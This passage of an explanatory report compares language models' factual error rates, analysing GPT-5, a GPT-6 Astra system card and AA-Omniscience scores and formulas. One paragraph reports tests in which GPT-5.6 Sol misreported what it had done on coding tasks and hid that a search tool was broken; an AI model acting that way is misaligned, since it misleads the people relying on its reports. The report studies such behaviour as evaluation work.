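| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |

With browsing, the reasoning model o3 made errors about as often as GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking made errors less than half as often as gpt-5-main. Training a model to reason therefore does not have to increase falsehoods.

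The improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main came with a larger loss of true claims than the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. An average answer from gpt-5-thinking has about 0.8 fewer false claims than one from o3 and 0.5 fewer true ones. An average answer from gpt-5-main has only about 0.4 fewer false claims than one from GPT-4o and 0.9 fewer true ones. A developer could get much of gpt-5-main's improvement by having GPT-4o write shorter answers and leave out its lowest-confidence claims. Even so, the share of answers with a major error fell by almost half with gpt-5-main, so the errors that disappeared may have been the more serious ones.

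### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The difference was largest at the settings where the model reasons least.

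Neither measure counts true claims. The first favours short answers, which have fewer chances to contain an error. The second somewhat favours any new model, because a model that errs just as often but on different points will repeat fewer of the old errors.

The card also contains some indirect evidence that Astra's lower error rate isn't explained by shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations, Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's 3,228. On the general version of HealthBench, the averages were 1,760 and 1,764. If Astra's answers are no shorter elsewhere, its lower error rate reflects better claims, or at least a better choice of claims. OpenAI corrects its HealthBench scores for length because long answers have more chances to earn points. The factuality test needs the opposite correction because it favors short answers.

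OpenAI also tested how often models make false statements about their own work. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported what it had done four times as often as Astra. On tasks that needed a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often as Astra. A model can't pass the search test by saying less, because it has to mention that the tool isn't working.

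### Right, wrong and withheld answers on AA-Omniscience

For a comparison across developers, the most useful source is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones, $p$ partly correct ones and $a$ abstentions, the main score is

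$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

This score is effective reliability times 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, so the score rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident. The three-valued reward in *TruthRL* has the same threshold.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", $i/(i+p+a)$, which is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not get right. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a main score of 20, which means the model was wrong on 37% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was 86%, although only about 39% of the answers it gave were wrong.

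The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 1%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a main score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Two published figures are enough to recover how often a model was right and wrong. Carbon has a main score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so

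$$c-i=54,\qquad i=0.11\,(100-c),$$

which gives $c\approx58.6$ and $i\approx4.6$ per hundred questions. For the other two models in the table, the number of errors is the accuracy minus the main score.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or withheld | Main score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
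| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the revised test, but it was wrong more than four times as often as Carbon. Per hundred questions, Carbon gave about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than Claude. Claude is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later but is unlikely for a pharmacist.

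Claude might be able to match Carbon by abstaining more, but it would have to withhold 79% of its wrong answers and only 14% of its right ones. If its confidence scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, that would require an AUROC of about 0.91, which is above most of the results that Yona and colleagues reviewed. So Carbon's lead probably comes from more than applying a stricter threshold to similar confidence scores. Artificial Analysis could check this by collecting a confidence score with every answer and comparing the models at equal coverage.

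A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It was not among the top three by main score, so it got at most about half of the questions right. Opus 5.5's accuracy was no higher than 66%, so it was wrong on at most about 18% of the questions.

The scores have improved greatly in a year. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The questions have since been revised, so the scores can't be compared exactly, but the revision lowered most models' scores and so can't explain the rise. Memorisation of the published questions doesn't seem to be a large factor either, because scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

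The ranking of developers by hallucination rate has also changed. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, the lowest being 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. A year later, one of Anthropic's models has the highest accuracy but a hallucination rate of about 69%, and two of Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates. A developer's willingness to let its models abstain can evidently change a lot from one generation to the next.

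### What developers disclose about the cause

These results would be better evidence about training objectives if the developers had described the objectives they used. In its account of Astra's training, OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. The account doesn't mention a reward for factual accuracy or abstention, or attribute the drop in factual errors to a particular change. The AA-Omniscience scores for Gemini 4 and Claude measure the finished models, so they can't show whether Google used a penalty for wrong answers, different examples or something else.

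A model's size, rather than its training objective, may explain why it makes fewer false statements. A larger model can store more facts under the same objective, so it makes fewer errors even if it is no better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly. When Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis suggested that the reason might be its size, since Elon Musk had said that it has 3 trillion parameters.

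Search is another, and its effect can be much larger than that of training. Luo and colleagues also tested their models with retrieved documents. On biographies, documents alone raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 39.9 to 84.4, while their training method alone raised it to 49.7. On another set of factual questions, documents and training each added about two points. If a developer releases a model with both a better search tool and a new training reward, an outsider who sees only the lower error rate can't tell how much each contributed.

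Researchers who publish their objectives mostly work with small open models. Meta's researchers, for example, described their pretraining judge in detail but measured its effect on factuality in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. A developer of a leading model could close much of this gap without publishing its data or code. It would need to train two copies of the model, one with the factuality objective and one without, test both with search switched off, and report how often each answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.
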